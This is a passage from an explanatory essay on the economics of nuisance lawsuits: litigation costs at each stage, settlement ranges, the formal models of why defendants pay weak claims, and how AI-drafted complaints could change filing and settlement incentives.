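# Cheap Automated Litigation and the Economics of Nuisance Settlements

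## Why a claim that would lose in court can be worth money

A nuisance suit is a lawsuit with little chance of winning that a claimant brings to extract a settlement. A defendant who knows the claim is weak may still pay, because defeating a lawsuit costs money and in the United States the winner usually does not get that money back. A nuisance settlement is a payment that a defendant makes mainly to avoid the cost of defending. Sichelman (2008), in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, compares the defendant to a driver who pays a meritless $50 traffic ticket because fighting it would cost $150.

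Economists have studied nuisance suits since the early 1980s, mostly with formal models, because parties tend to keep settlement terms confidential. Bringing a suit has recently become cheaper because an AI system can draft a complaint for almost nothing. Pro se litigants (people who represent themselves in court) also file more suits than they did a few years ago. Cheap drafting will bring in some weak claims filed in the hope of a payment, and some sound claims that were once too small to justify a lawyer's fee. How much defendants pay depends on how costs are spread across the stages of a lawsuit and which side has to spend first.

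### The stages of a suit and who pays at each

A civil suit in a US federal court begins with a complaint, in which the claimant describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for a remedy. At this point only the claimant has to spend anything. Someone must investigate the facts, research the law and write the complaint. The claimant then pays the court's fee and has a copy delivered to the defendant, a step called service. The filing cost is the total of these expenses.

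Filing a civil suit in a federal district court now costs $411. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York's *Notice Regarding Fee Changes* (2023) lists $350 of this as the basic filing fee. The rest is an administrative fee, which rose from $55 to $61 on 1 December 2026 under the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*. Claimants who cannot afford to pay can ask the court to waive the fee, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. A flow chart from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas shows that the clerk also prepares and serves the summons for claimants who get the waiver, so they save most of the cost of service too.

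Lawyers' time has usually cost much more than the filing fee. The best-known estimates date from 2012, when the National Center for State Courts, a research body, asked members of an association of experienced trial lawyers how many hours a "typical" case takes. *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013) reports that the median car-accident case took each side 12.5 hours of lawyer and paralegal time to get under way, or about $2,400 at the median rates of the day. Only 312 of roughly 6,500 members replied, some of them in part, and many found a "typical" case hard to picture, so the figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

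Once served with a complaint, a defendant generally has 21 days to answer. A defendant who does nothing risks a default judgment, in which the court finds for the claimant without a contest, so even a hopeless claim can succeed if the defendant ignores it. Before answering, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss. U.S. Courts list the usual grounds: the court has no authority over the case, service was defective, the complaint states no claim that the law recognises, or the claimant cannot show a connection to any harm. The defendant has to research and draft the motion, and the claimant has to do some of the same work to oppose it. The motion works best against claims that are legally flawed. Judges generally take the alleged facts as true at this stage, so a competently written complaint can survive even if its story is false.

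If the case survives, both sides start spending heavily. The judge holds a conference and sets deadlines for initial disclosures, discovery and motions that could end the case, according to *I filed a complaint and served the defendant, now what?*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin provides for people without lawyers. Discovery is the exchange of evidence before trial. The parties hand over documents, answer written questions and sit for depositions, where a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath while a court reporter records every word. In the 2012 survey, discovery took 19 to 25 percent of total hours, depending on the type of case.

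Discovery can burden one side more than the other. In interviews published by U.S. Courts, lawyers attributed the problems with electronic records mainly to the volume that large companies hold. An individual suing a large company may have a folder of emails to produce, while the company has servers full of them. The statistical evidence is less clear. Lee and Willging (2010), in *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases*, surveyed lawyers in federal cases that closed at the end of 2008. They found that each dispute over electronic records was associated with about 10 percent higher costs for either side, and each deposition of a non-expert witness with about 5 percent higher costs. But defendants who produced electronic records without requesting any did not have significantly higher costs once the analysis controlled for the stakes, the complexity of the case and the size of the law firm.

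After discovery, or sometimes earlier, either side can file a motion for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial on the grounds that no factual dispute requires one and the law clearly favours that side. This is often a defendant's first realistic chance to end a claim that has no evidence behind it, and it comes late in the case. The motion is also expensive. In Lee and Willging's data, costs were about 22 percent higher for defendants and 24 percent higher for claimants in cases with a summary judgment ruling.

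Trial is the most expensive stage, taking between 34 and 46 percent of all hours in the 2012 survey. The claimant must persuade the jury, or the judge sitting alone, that its version is more likely true than not. The median bill per side, from the first client meeting through the motions after the verdict, was about $43,000 for a car accident, $88,000 for an employment dispute, $91,000 for a contract case and $122,000 for professional malpractice, all in 2012 dollars. Few parties pay the full amount, because the overwhelming majority of civil cases end earlier, by a judge's ruling or settlement.

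The continuation cost is what the claimant must spend after filing to reach judgment. The defence cost is what the defendant must spend to answer and defeat the suit, apart from any award.

### Merit and expected value

People who complain about frivolous suits often confuse whether a claim deserves to win with whether it would pay to litigate it. The second depends on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* (Bone 1997) gives the example of a claimant with an 80 percent chance of a $50,000 award, which makes the expected award $40,000. If taking the case to judgment would cost the claimant $45,000, the suit loses $5,000 on average and is a negative-expected-value suit.

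For Bone, a claim's merit depends on whether the defendant is in fact liable on the legal theory the claimant invokes, not on her odds in court. He imagines a claimant who thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the defendant did what the complaint alleges, but who sues where juries err so often in claimants' favour that she puts her chance of winning at 80 percent. Most people would still call that suit frivolous. In practice, claims with more merit are usually more likely to win because, as Bone argues, a judge or jury is less likely to err when the evidence is lopsided. The chance of winning is therefore a reasonable but imperfect proxy for merit in the models.

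A claim's merit does not by itself determine whether its expected value is positive. Bone describes a product-liability claim with a 60 percent chance of winning $500,000 that would cost the claimant $350,000 to pursue because the science is complicated. Its expected value is minus $50,000, though it is not frivolous. Sichelman describes a claim with a 0.5 percent chance of winning $1 billion that would cost $4 million to try. It is almost certain to fail, but it is worth trying because its expected award of $5 million exceeds the cost.

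Writers have not always distinguished suits that are unlikely to succeed from suits that cost more than they are likely to win. In *Nuisance Suits*, Rasmusen (1996) requires both a low probability of success and costs that the claimant's prospects would not justify. David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell, who developed the best-known model of nuisance suits, required both in 1985 but, on Sichelman's reading, had dropped the first condition by 2006. The distinction matters for policy because a remedy aimed at every suit that costs more than it is likely to win will also affect claimants to whom the defendant plainly owes money.

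### The settlement range

To see why parties settle, suppose both sides agree that the claimant has a chance p of winning an award J. Each side pays its own lawyers, and going on to judgment would cost the claimant a further c and the defendant a further d.

The claimant who goes on can expect pJ, less the cost of getting there, so any offer above pJ − c leaves the claimant better off. The defendant who goes on can expect to pay pJ and its own lawyers as well, so any payment below pJ + d is a saving. A settlement S suits both when

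pJ − c ≤ S ≤ pJ + d.

This is the settlement range, and its width is c + d, the money the two sides save by avoiding a trial. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, derives a more general form of this result, in which each side has its own estimate of the claimant's chance of winning. If the claimant's estimate is much higher than the defendant's, the range narrows and can disappear, in which case the dispute goes to trial.

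Here are three claims for which going on to judgment would cost each side $20,000.

| Claim | Expected award | Claimant's lower limit | Defendant's upper limit | Defence cost as share of upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 25% |
| 2% chance of $100,000 | $2,000 | −$18,000 | $22,000 | 91% |
| Certain to win $2,000 | $2,000 | −$18,000 | $22,000 | 91% |

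Most of what the defendant would pay reflects the likely award in the 60 percent case, but nearly all of it reflects defence costs in the 2 percent case. As p falls to zero, the upper limit falls only to d, so the defendant would pay up to $20,000 to settle a claim it was certain to defeat.

The defendant would pay that much if it believed the claimant would go on to judgment. But the claimant's lower limit in the same row is negative because going on would lose it $18,000, so it would do better to drop the suit if the defendant refused to settle. Rasmusen calls it a misconception that high defence costs alone produce a settlement. If the claimant would drop the suit after a refusal, the defendant can refuse, however large d is. The claimant needs either a credible threat, meaning a threat to go on to judgment that it would find worth carrying out, or a way to make the defendant spend money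 before the bluff is discovered. Bebchuk (1998), in *Negative Expected Value Suits*, asks where the power to extract a settlement could come from in such a case. Bebchuk and Klement (2009), in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, review several answers, including the defendant's ignorance of how weak the claim is and, as in Rosenberg and Shavell's model, costs that fall on the defendant first.

### Weak claims and small claims

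The second and third rows of the table are identical after the first column because the formula uses only the expected award. One row is a long shot at $100,000 and the other might be a small unpaid bill that the customer undoubtedly owes, but their expected awards are the same.

Sichelman gives the example of a musician who loses $45,000 in profits because a website copies and sells her songs. She is virtually certain to win, but litigating to judgment would cost $50,000 and she cannot recover her legal fees. Like someone with a hopeless claim, she would lose money by litigating to judgment, so if the website could credibly refuse to settle, she would have no reason to sue.

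Such cases are probably not rare, because litigation costs fall more slowly than the amount at stake. Lee and Willging found that a 1 percent increase in the amount at stake was associated with an increase of only about 0.25 percent in each side's costs. If that relation holds over a wide range, a suit over one-tenth as much money still costs more than half as much to litigate. High costs therefore deter small claims regardless of merit, and lower costs lead to more small claims, both sound and unsound.

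The answer changes somewhat with the rule on who pays the lawyers. The table assumes the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs whatever the result. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' lawyers, and Thompson's formulas give a lower limit of pJ − (1 − p)(c + d) and an upper limit of p(J + c + d). For the 2 percent claim, the defendant's limit drops from $22,000 to $2,800. The holder of the certain $2,000 claim can now credibly threaten to go to judgment, because they expect to recover all their legal costs. In theory, the English rule therefore separates two claims that look the same under the American rule, provided that both sides know the odds and the loser can pay.

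### Which of these costs AI lowers

Thompson divides a lawyer's work into legal search, constructing arguments, and writing, and expects generative AI to make all three cheaper for both claimants and defendants. In the stages above, this work includes researching a claim, drafting the complaint, replying to motions, and much of the paperwork of discovery, such as written questions and the answers to them.

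AI does not lower the court's fee, and somebody still has to serve the papers. Depositions and hearings take time even with good preparation, and expert witnesses still charge for their work (a median of $5,000 each in car-accident cases in 2012). A judge may also still punish a party or lawyer who files without making a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, as Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires. An AI system can write the complaint, but it cannot establish facts such as whether the claimant really slipped on a wet floor.

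The defendant saves on drafting too, but not necessarily as much. An individual can sue without a lawyer, but federal courts generally require a corporation to have one, so a corporate defendant must still pay a lawyer to read the complaint, check the draft answer and sign it.

The saving also depends on how far the claimant plans to take the suit. Starting a case took only 6 to 12 percent of the hours in the 2012 survey, so cheap drafting of the complaint does little for a claimant who plans to go to a verdict. For one who hopes to settle within weeks of filing, starting the case is nearly the whole expense, and without the lawyer's hours, all that remains is the filing fee, the cost of service and an evening's work. This is as true for someone owed $2,000 on an unpaid bill as for someone with a 2 percent chance of winning $100,000.

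## Formal models of why defendants pay weak claimants

Economists have found several reasons for a defendant to pay a claimant who would drop her suit if he refused. In some models, the defendant must spend money before the claimant decides whether to continue. In others, the defendant cannot tell a bluff from a real threat. In still others, the claimant spends her money in steps, each small enough to be worth taking.

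One invented claim can illustrate most of these models. A claimant demands $20,000 and has a 3 percent chance of winning it, so the expected award is $600. The filing cost is $3,405, mostly for a lawyer's time, and the continuation cost is $10,000. Once she has filed, she would therefore lose another $9,400 on average by going on to judgment. The defendant, a company, would spend $15,000 on the whole defence, including $8,000 on a first response to the complaint.

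### The defendant has to respond first

Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, based their explanation on default judgment. The claimant pays to file and demands a sum. The defendant can pay it, ignore the suit and lose the full amount claimed, or pay to defend. The claimant has to choose between dropping the suit and paying to continue only after the defendant has paid to defend. The model assumes that both sides know the costs and the odds, are risk-neutral, and disbelieve any threat the other would not want to carry out.

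Economists solve such a model by backward induction, starting with the last decision. Here the claimant decides last, and she would drop the suit rather than spend $10,000 on a chance worth $600. The defendant foresees this, but it would have to spend $8,000 to reach that point, and ignoring the suit would cost it $20,000. Settling for any amount below $8,000 is cheaper than either. The claimant foresees that and files, since she can collect far more than her filing cost.

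Rosenberg and Shavell assume the claimant makes one final demand, so she collects the whole $8,000 and clears $4,595. Bone thinks this gives her too much because both sides have some bargaining power. He expects a payment between zero and the cost of a response. If the two sides split the $8,000 saving equally, the settlement is $4,000 and the claimant clears $595, even though she would never have taken the claim to judgment.

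In general, a claimant who would not go to trial can demand up to the cost of the defence or the amount claimed, whichever is smaller, regardless of her chance of winning. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, a claimant has a 70 percent chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 to go to trial. She would lose $40 on average at trial, yet she can collect up to the $200 that a defence would cost. Someone with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000 from the same defendant can collect just as much. The model therefore explains how people with sound but small claims, as well as those with hopeless ones, get something.

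A claimant can obtain a settlement by sending a letter, without filing suit, if the defendant believes she would file. In the model, the payment is then lower by the filing cost she saves. These settlements do not appear in court records.

The model depends heavily on the cost of the first response. With an equal split, the suit pays only if responding costs more than twice as much as filing. In the example, responding costs $8,000, not much more than the $6,810 that is twice the filing cost. In Bone's illustration, filing costs $500 and responding costs $1,000, so the claimant makes no profit. He argues that a defendant who knows the facts can respond with simple denials, after which the claimant has to spend money to move the case along. For ordinary car accidents, the 2012 survey of trial lawyers gives him some support. Each side spent the same time getting the median case under way, and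 when both sides spend equal amounts at the start, an equal split cannot cover the claimant's costs.

Rosenberg and Shavell anticipated part of this objection. They regarded a motion to dismiss as the defendant's only fairly cheap defence, and thought that a skilled claimant could get past it and force the defendant to gather evidence for summary judgment. Their argument also doesn't need a literal default. It works whenever the claimant will probably win unless the defendant spends more than she has spent, so it fits best where an allegation is cheap to make and expensive to disprove. It also needs the American rule, because a defendant that could recover its $8,000 would respond.

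### The defendant cannot tell who is bluffing

Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, accepted that the expense of a first response might explain many of these settlements. He thought it unlikely to explain all of them, because in many cases the defendant has to spend very little before the claimant must spend something too. His own explanation is that the claimant knows something the defendant does not, such as how serious her losses are or how much money, time and worry a trial would involve for her.

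In his model, filing is free and the defendant makes a single offer, S. In the notation used earlier, a trial is worth V = pJ − c to the claimant, and she accepts any offer at least that large. If V is negative, she is bluffing, meaning she would drop the suit if offered nothing. Her claim may be weak, or sound but too small to justify a trial. The defendant knows how V is distributed among claimants but not its value for the claimant he faces.

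Suppose the defendant considers raising its offer by a dollar. It would pay an extra dollar to everyone who would have accepted the lower offer anyway, a share F(S) of all claimants. In return, a few more claimants would settle instead of going to trial. Each of them saves the defendant c + d, because a claimant on the borderline accepts pJ − c, while trying her case would cost the defendant pJ + d. If f(S) is the share of claimants whom the extra dollar brings in, the best offer satisfies

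F(S) = (c + d) f(S).

Bluffing claimants accept any positive offer, so they get paid whenever the defendant finds it worthwhile to make one. Bebchuk proves that higher trial costs on either side make an offer more likely and larger, and that a higher proportion of bluffers has the opposite effect.

He gives no numbers, but a simple case is easy to solve. Suppose a trial costs the two sides $25,000 in total, as in the running example, and the value of a trial to claimants who are not bluffing is uniformly distributed between zero and $40,000. If a share α of all claimants are bluffing, the defendant's best offer is $25,000 − $40,000 × α/(1 − α), or zero if that is negative.

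| Share of claimants who are bluffing | Defendant's best offer | Share of the other claimants who go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25,000 | 37.5% |
| 20% | $15,000 | 62.5% |
| 30% | about $7,900 | 80% |
| 40% | nothing | 100% |

When a fifth of claimants are bluffing, each bluffer collects $15,000. The defendant bears part of the cost. Claimants with real threats also bear part of it, because they receive lower offers and go to trial more often. Once bluffers make up more than about 38 percent of claimants, the defendant stops making offers and the bluffers collect nothing.

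Filing is free in Bebchuk's model, so it cannot explain how many bluffers will sue. Avery Katz, a legal scholar, published a model in 1990 that does explain this. Bone illustrates it with a shopper, John, who trips over his own shoelaces in Mary's grocery and considers claiming that he slipped on a puddle. John will not lie under oath, so he would never go to trial. Filing costs $1,000 and a trial costs each side $10,000. A shopper who really slipped has an 80 percent chance of winning $50,000, so on average a trial is worth $30,000 to him and would cost Mary $50,000.

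If fewer than 40 percent of potential claimants are fakers, Mary does best by paying everyone $30,000, and every faker sues. Above that share, paying everyone costs her too much, but if she refused everyone, the fakers would stay away and she would be trying only genuine claims that she could have settled for less. She therefore refuses just often enough to make fakers indifferent about filing, which means giving each a settlement chance of about 3 percent, the $1,000 filing cost divided by the $30,000 payment. If half of potential claimants are fakers, about two-thirds of the fakers sue, and about 97 percent of genuine claimants have to go to trial. Bone concludes that the worst effect of frivolous suits is the harm they do to the settlement of legitimate ones.

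Both models allow only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which Bone suspects is their most troublesome assumption. Bebchuk also lets only the defendant make offers, so the defendant learns nothing from what a claimant demands. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (He, 2018) instead has the informed claimant make a demand before filing, and lets anyone enter the bargaining for free. It models disputes such as those brought by companies that own patents but make no products.

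The defendant also has to be truly ignorant. Bone's counterexample is a dispute over whether a contractor built to specification, where both sides know how the negotiations went and can inspect the building. When the claimant does know more, discovery can narrow the gap, but the defendant has to pay for it. Rasmusen adds that a defendant may be ignorant of the law as well as the facts, especially before hiring a lawyer.

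A defendant may also be unsure whether the claimant will give up before judgment. Rasmusen supposes a probability θ that the claimant is irrational or bears a grudge, and will go to judgment even at a loss. Refusing to pay then costs the defendant θ(pJ + d) on average, and a rational claimant can demand that much by pretending to be stubborn. In the running example this is θ × $15,600, which exceeds the filing cost if the defendant sees more than about a 22 percent chance that the claimant will go to judgment even at a loss.

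In Bone's own model, the plaintiff rather than the defendant is uninformed. Paul has dizzy spells after an operation and does not know whether his surgeon, Susan, made a mistake, but Susan does. The model assumes that half of such claims have no merit, filing costs $1,000 and discovery costs $5,000. Paul can pay for an investigation before he sues, or he can sue first and see whether Susan makes an offer. If investigating costs less than $500, patients always investigate and file only sound claims. If it costs more than $3,000, they never investigate and all of them sue. Between those amounts, only some investigate.

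These patients sue because suing is the cheapest way to find out whether they have a case. They are not collecting nuisance settlements, because Susan never pays a claim she knows is meritless. She sometimes refuses to pay sound claims too, hoping the patients will take the refusal as a bad sign and give up. When an investigation costs $5,000, about 7 percent of sound claims are dropped this way.

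### The claimant spends in stages

Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, found another way a threat to sue can be credible, even when both sides are fully informed. In his main example, which Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) restate and then criticize in *Advantage Defendant*, the expected award is 100 and going to judgment costs each side 140. If the claimant had to commit the whole 140 at once, she would expect to lose 40, so she would not proceed and the defendant could safely refuse to pay.

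Now suppose that each side spends 70 in a first stage and 70 in a second, and that they can bargain before each stage. Backward induction starts just before the second stage. The claimant cannot recover her first 70, so she would go on, because spending another 70 brings an expected award of 100, a gain of 30. The defendant would lose 170, the expected award plus its own second 70. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between 30 and 170 to going on. Bebchuk assumes that each side has an even chance of making the final offer. The claimant would ask for 170 and the defendant would offer 30, so the average settlement is 100.

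Before the first stage, the claimant can therefore spend 70 to reach a settlement worth 100, so her threat to begin is credible too. She would accept anything above 30 and the defendant would pay anything below 170, so they again settle for 100 on average, before either has spent anything. The claimant receives 100 from a suit that would lose her 40 if she took it to judgment.

The argument works as long as each stage costs the claimant less than the settlement she can expect after completing it. A companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk 1996), shows that dividing the costs more finely can help the claimant and never hurts her. It concludes that credible threats arise in many more cases than economists had thought, including many with small stakes. Rasmusen compares the result to a dollar auction, in which the losing bidder also pays. Each further bid looks worthwhile,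 but the contest as a whole is ruinous, and a settlement lets both sides leave it.

Staging helps a claimant more when her claim is sound but expensive to prove than when it is unlikely to win. In the running example, the expected award is only $600, so the claimant would go through the last stage only if it cost her less than that, and a trial would cost several times as much. Bone similarly argues that a frivolous claimant will struggle to make a credible threat at every step, because she will probably face a motion for summary judgment and an expensive stage somewhere before trial. Unless the stakes are unusually high, he expects her to collect about as much as in Rosenberg and Shavell's model.

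He allows one exception, a late stage in which the claimant can force the defendant to spend money while spending none herself. He thinks such stages are rare once the pleadings are complete. In discovery, for instance, both sides usually make their requests at about the same time. In Rasmusen's account, a claimant can instead make a threat credible by paying for the litigation in advance. A claimant who employs a lawyer on a flat salary spends nothing extra by continuing a weak suit, provided the lawyer has no better use for the time.

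Schwartz and Wickelgren accept Bebchuk's arithmetic but reject his account of bargaining. They argue that in a real negotiation, anyone who makes an offer has to listen to the reply. Suppose the claimant asks for 100 before the second stage. The defendant can offer 30, or 31 so that she clearly prefers to settle. Continuing is worth only 30 to her, so she has no reason to carry out her threat, and the defendant has no reason to raise its offer, even if she makes another demand. The settlement before the second stage is therefore about 30, and nobody would spend 70 on the first stage to get it. Since her threat to begin the first stage isn't credible, the defendant pays nothing.

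The result provably holds for any number of stages. If the claimant spends another dollar, the settlement rises by a dollar, so she only recovers what she spent.

Splitting a defence into stages can, however, help a defendant whose defence costs more than it saves. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and the defendant can raise a defence that would cost each side 140 and reduce the claim's value to 100. If the defendant had to spend the 140 all at once, its threat to do so would not be credible, because the defence would save it only 100. If the spending is split into two stages of 70, the defendant would be willing to finish the defence after the first stage, since another 70 would then save it 100. The claimant can foresee that she would then have to spend another 70 to pursue a claim worth 100, so the defendant would offer her only 30. Because she would have to spend 70 in the first stage to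 get that offer, she drops the claim.

This reply to Bebchuk works only if the defendant loses nothing by waiting. In Schwartz and Wickelgren's model, the parties can exchange offers indefinitely, and neither pays for the next stage until the talks end and the claimant proceeds. In a real suit, the court's deadlines usually keep running during talks, so a defendant that keeps answering "30" may have to file a motion or produce documents in the meantime. Schwartz and Wickelgren expressly set aside Rosenberg and Shavell's argument and the arguments that rely on a party's ignorance, so their criticism applies only to the staging argument, and only where both sides know what the claim is worth.

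They are also reluctant to conclude that defendants should pay less. Some suits that benefit society are profitable only if the claimant can capture part of what the defendant saves by settling. Schwartz had already complained, in *Can Suits with Negative Expected Value Really Be Profitable?* (2003), that no one had systematically justified the belief that claimants get too much for unmeritorious claims. The models of nuisance suits do not settle whether that belief is right. *"Piggyback" Lawsuits and Deterrence* (Miceli and Stone, 2013) pointed out that economists had studied the effects of such suits on litigation costs and settlement decisions, but not on deterrence.

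### What a suit can uncover

In Bebchuk's example, nobody learns anything between the two stages. Grundfest and Huang (2006), in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, compare a lawsuit to a research project that a company can abandon if the early results are bad. They keep Bebchuk's expected award of 100, his two stages of 70 and the equal split, but add a ruling between the stages. The ruling makes the claim worth either a high or a low amount, with equal odds and an average of 100.

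Suppose the two amounts are 180 and 20. After a bad ruling the claimant drops the suit, because she would not spend 70 to win 20. After a good one the parties settle for 180. They therefore settle at the outset for 90, the average of 0 and 180, which is slightly less than they would settle for without the ruling. If the amounts are 130 and 70, she again drops the suit after a bad ruling. The average settlement is now 65, less than the 70 she would spend on the first stage, so the suit is worth nothing. Grundfest and Huang call the range of high amounts from 130 to 140 a dead zone. Beyond 140 the suit regains its value and the settlement rises again.

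Grundfest and Huang prove that every negative-expected-value suit becomes credible if the possible news is dramatic enough. In this version, though, the settlement exceeds 100 only if the low amount is negative, which would mean the claimant had to pay the defendant. They acknowledge the difficulty and attribute it to their simplifying assumption that only two outcomes are possible.

Schwartz and Wickelgren's objection also does not apply to some suits in which the claimant learns about her claim as she litigates. Suppose the two stages still cost 70 each, but the first has a 10 percent chance of turning up a document that makes the claim worth 1,000, and otherwise proves it worthless. The claim is still worth 100 on average. A claimant who pays for the second stage only if she finds the document can expect to gain 0.1 × (1,000 − 70) − 70 = 23. Her threat to begin is therefore credible even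 if she captures none of the defendant's savings. The example fits a claimant who suspects wrongdoing but cannot yet prove it. A claimant who knows that her story is false has no such document to find, though she may still hope that the judge makes a mistake.

### Defendants who expect more suits

The models so far treat each suit separately, but an insurer or a retail chain has to consider whether paying one claimant will attract others. Rosenberg and Shavell briefly gave two reasons why such a repeat defendant might ward off nuisance suits. First, it can reuse its work. If 1,000 suits raise the same issue, and the defendant would spend $20,000 on common preparation and $50 on the details of each suit, the average defence costs $70. Anyone who would have to spend more than that to file should not sue. Second, a defendant can acquire a reputation for toughness by refusing to settle. *Optimal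 Deterrence of Nuisance Suits by Repeat Defendants* (Miceli 1993) and work by several later economists took up the problem.

In the running example, settling for $4,000 costs the defendant less than an $8,000 response for each claim. But the claimant nets only $595 from a settlement, so filing is worthwhile only if she has at least an 85 percent chance of getting one. A defendant that unpredictably refused slightly more than 15 percent of such claims would make filing unprofitable, provided potential claimants knew about the refusals. The share it has to refuse rises as filing becomes cheaper.

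A policy of refusing every nuisance claim can also save the defendant money. Fighting costs twice as much as settling, so the policy is worthwhile if the suits stop soon enough. Suppose the suits would otherwise arrive at a steady rate forever, and the defendant values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, as Bone assumes. The policy then saves money if fighting ends the suits within about six and a half years. Bone's own numbers make the policy look easier to justify than it is, because his defendant pays $50,000 to settle a suit it could fight for $20,000, and it should fight that suit even if it never expects another.

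A defendant's reputation for refusing to pay deters claimants only if they hear about it. Bone expects them to learn of it through their lawyers, who follow professional publications and talk to colleagues. Lawyers who work for a share of the award also have good reason to avoid defendants who never pay. A pro se litigant has no lawyer to tell them about the defendant's reputation. Bone also concedes that such a reputation does not deter people who can sue at almost no cost, such as prisoners who file for themselves.

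The defendant must also have a reason to keep fighting. If everyone knew which suit would be the last, the defendant would pay that claimant, since there would be no later claimants to deter. Fighting the second-to-last suit would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier suit. Bone thinks a corporation escapes this problem because it has no fixed end date. But its in-house lawyers might prefer to settle even when fighting would be better for the company, and Bone knew of no data on how often they do.

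Refusing to settle costs a defendant more when it cannot tell genuine claims from nuisance claims. Mary could refuse to settle with any shopper who reports a fall, but each genuine claimant she refuses would cost her $50,000 at trial instead of $30,000 in settlement. Refusing to settle suits a defendant that can cheaply identify nuisance suits and refuse only those.

Claimants and their lawyers can also build reputations. Grundfest and Huang cite Farmer and Pecorino's *A Reputation for Being a Nuisance* (1998) for the idea that a lawyer's reputation for pursuing negative-expected-value suits can explain why defendants settle them. In the running example, taking one claim to judgment after filing loses $9,400 on average. But defendants who expect the claimant to go that far would pay up to $15,600 to settle, compared with $8,000 if they expect the claimant to give up after the first response.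 Bone thinks such reputations are rare because a lawyer would have to become publicly known for litigating frivolous suits, whereas a defendant can refuse to pay and remain respectable. Rasmusen takes the possibility more seriously, but his claimant must expect to be in court again and be willing to lose money on the present case, which describes a high-volume plaintiff better than someone who sues once.

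## What the models predict when the claimant's costs approach zero

Thompson adapts a model by Rosenberg and Shavell, who took the costs of filing and defending as given, by letting generative AI lower both. In his version, two accident victims bring claims against Genevieve. Quincy's claim is sound and Oliver's has no merit. Filing costs Oliver f, and he drops the suit if Genevieve pays a lawyer d to defend it. She would settle for any amount below d, and he profits from any settlement above f, so he sues whenever f is less than d.

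Thompson expects more weak suits if AI lowers the filing cost faster than the defence cost, because the gap between them widens, and fewer if the defence cost falls faster. He does not predict which cost will fall faster. He first says that Genevieve does not know which claim is sound, but then works out her best response to each man separately, as though she did. His result therefore fits a defendant who recognises a weak claim and pays anyway because fighting it would cost more.

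### Cheaper litigation for both sides

Thompson's other main result is that lower costs can prevent settlement when the claimant would go to trial. Suppose a claimant who has lost $100,000 puts her chance of winning at 70 percent, the defendant puts it at 50 percent, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. She would settle for $50,000 or more, and the defendant would pay up to $70,000. If AI halves both sides' costs, her minimum rises to $60,000 and the defendant's maximum falls to $60,000. If costs fall any further, her minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum and the case goes to trial.

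This happens only because the two sides disagree about the odds. If both put her chance of winning at 60 percent, they could still settle as long as a trial cost anything. Under the English rule, the settlement range in this example starts narrower, at $12,000, and closes once costs have fallen by 37.5 percent.

Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, repeats the prediction and adds a reason it might fail. Courts that risk being overwhelmed could raise filing fees or make standing harder to establish, which would push the cost of suing back up.

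Costs may also fall less than Thompson assumes. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, in Lawfare and at greater length in AI as Normal Technology, argue that when both sides become more productive, each has to do more work to get the same result. They point out that digitising documents could have made discovery cheaper, but litigators used the growing mass of files to drive up their opponents' costs.

A standard economic model of contests shows how litigation spending can stay the same when drafting gets cheaper. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and effort costs both sides the same, each spends a quarter of the amount at stake. If the cost of a page then halves for both, each produces twice as many pages and spends the same amount. The model ignores merit, so it exaggerates what extra pages can achieve. If total spending does stay the same, the settlement range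 does not narrow.

### Cheap filing

The claimant in the running example demands $20,000 and has a 3 percent chance of winning it. She spends $3,405 to file. The company settles for $4,000, half the $8,000 cost of a first response, so she clears $595. If an AI system drafts the complaint, her filing cost falls to $425, which covers the court fee, printing and postage. The company's response would still cost $8,000, so it still settles for $4,000. She then clears $3,575, six times as much.

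Cheap filing alone therefore increases the number of suits without raising the settlement in any one of them. At the old filing cost, a weak claim was worth bringing only if a first response would cost the defendant more than $6,810, but that threshold is now $850. The claims that have become worth bringing settle for less than $3,405 each, so the average nuisance settlement could fall even as the total paid rises.

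Demand letters are an exception, because cheap filing can raise the amount a claimant gets by threatening to sue even when it does not change what she would get by settling after filing. Before she files, she will accept anything above what she would net by suing, and the company will pay up to the $4,000 it would pay after she filed. When filing was expensive, a letter could bring in anything from $595 to $4,000. Now the least she would accept is $3,575.

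The company can also use AI. If this lowers the cost of its first response to $3,000, the settlement is $1,500 and the claimant gains $1,075. If the response costs $800, the settlement would be $400, less than her filing cost, so she does not sue. The company would have to cut its response cost by about three-quarters, to $2,040, to bring her gain back down to the original $595.

Thompson's word "faster" is also ambiguous in this example. When the cost of a response falls from $8,000 to $3,000, the company saves $5,000 and the claimant saves $2,980. The gap between their costs narrows, which by Thompson's measure means fewer weak suits. But the company's cost has fallen by 63 percent and the claimant's by 88 percent. With an equal split, a suit pays whenever the response costs more than twice as much as filing. The number of suits worth bringing therefore depends on the ratio of the two costs,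 so percentage changes are a better guide than dollar changes. The court fee limits how far the claimant's cost can fall, unless the court waives it.

It is unclear which side's costs will fall faster. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, expected legal technology to favour well-resourced parties that litigate often, which would help companies and their insurers. But a corporation still has to pay a lawyer to appear for it. A defendant that saves money on assessing claims also might not pay out less. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race* notes that an insurer could use automated assessment to refuse small claims, or to pay them sooner because each takes less work. It found no published evidence that such systems were eroding nuisance settlements.

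### Who the new claimants would be

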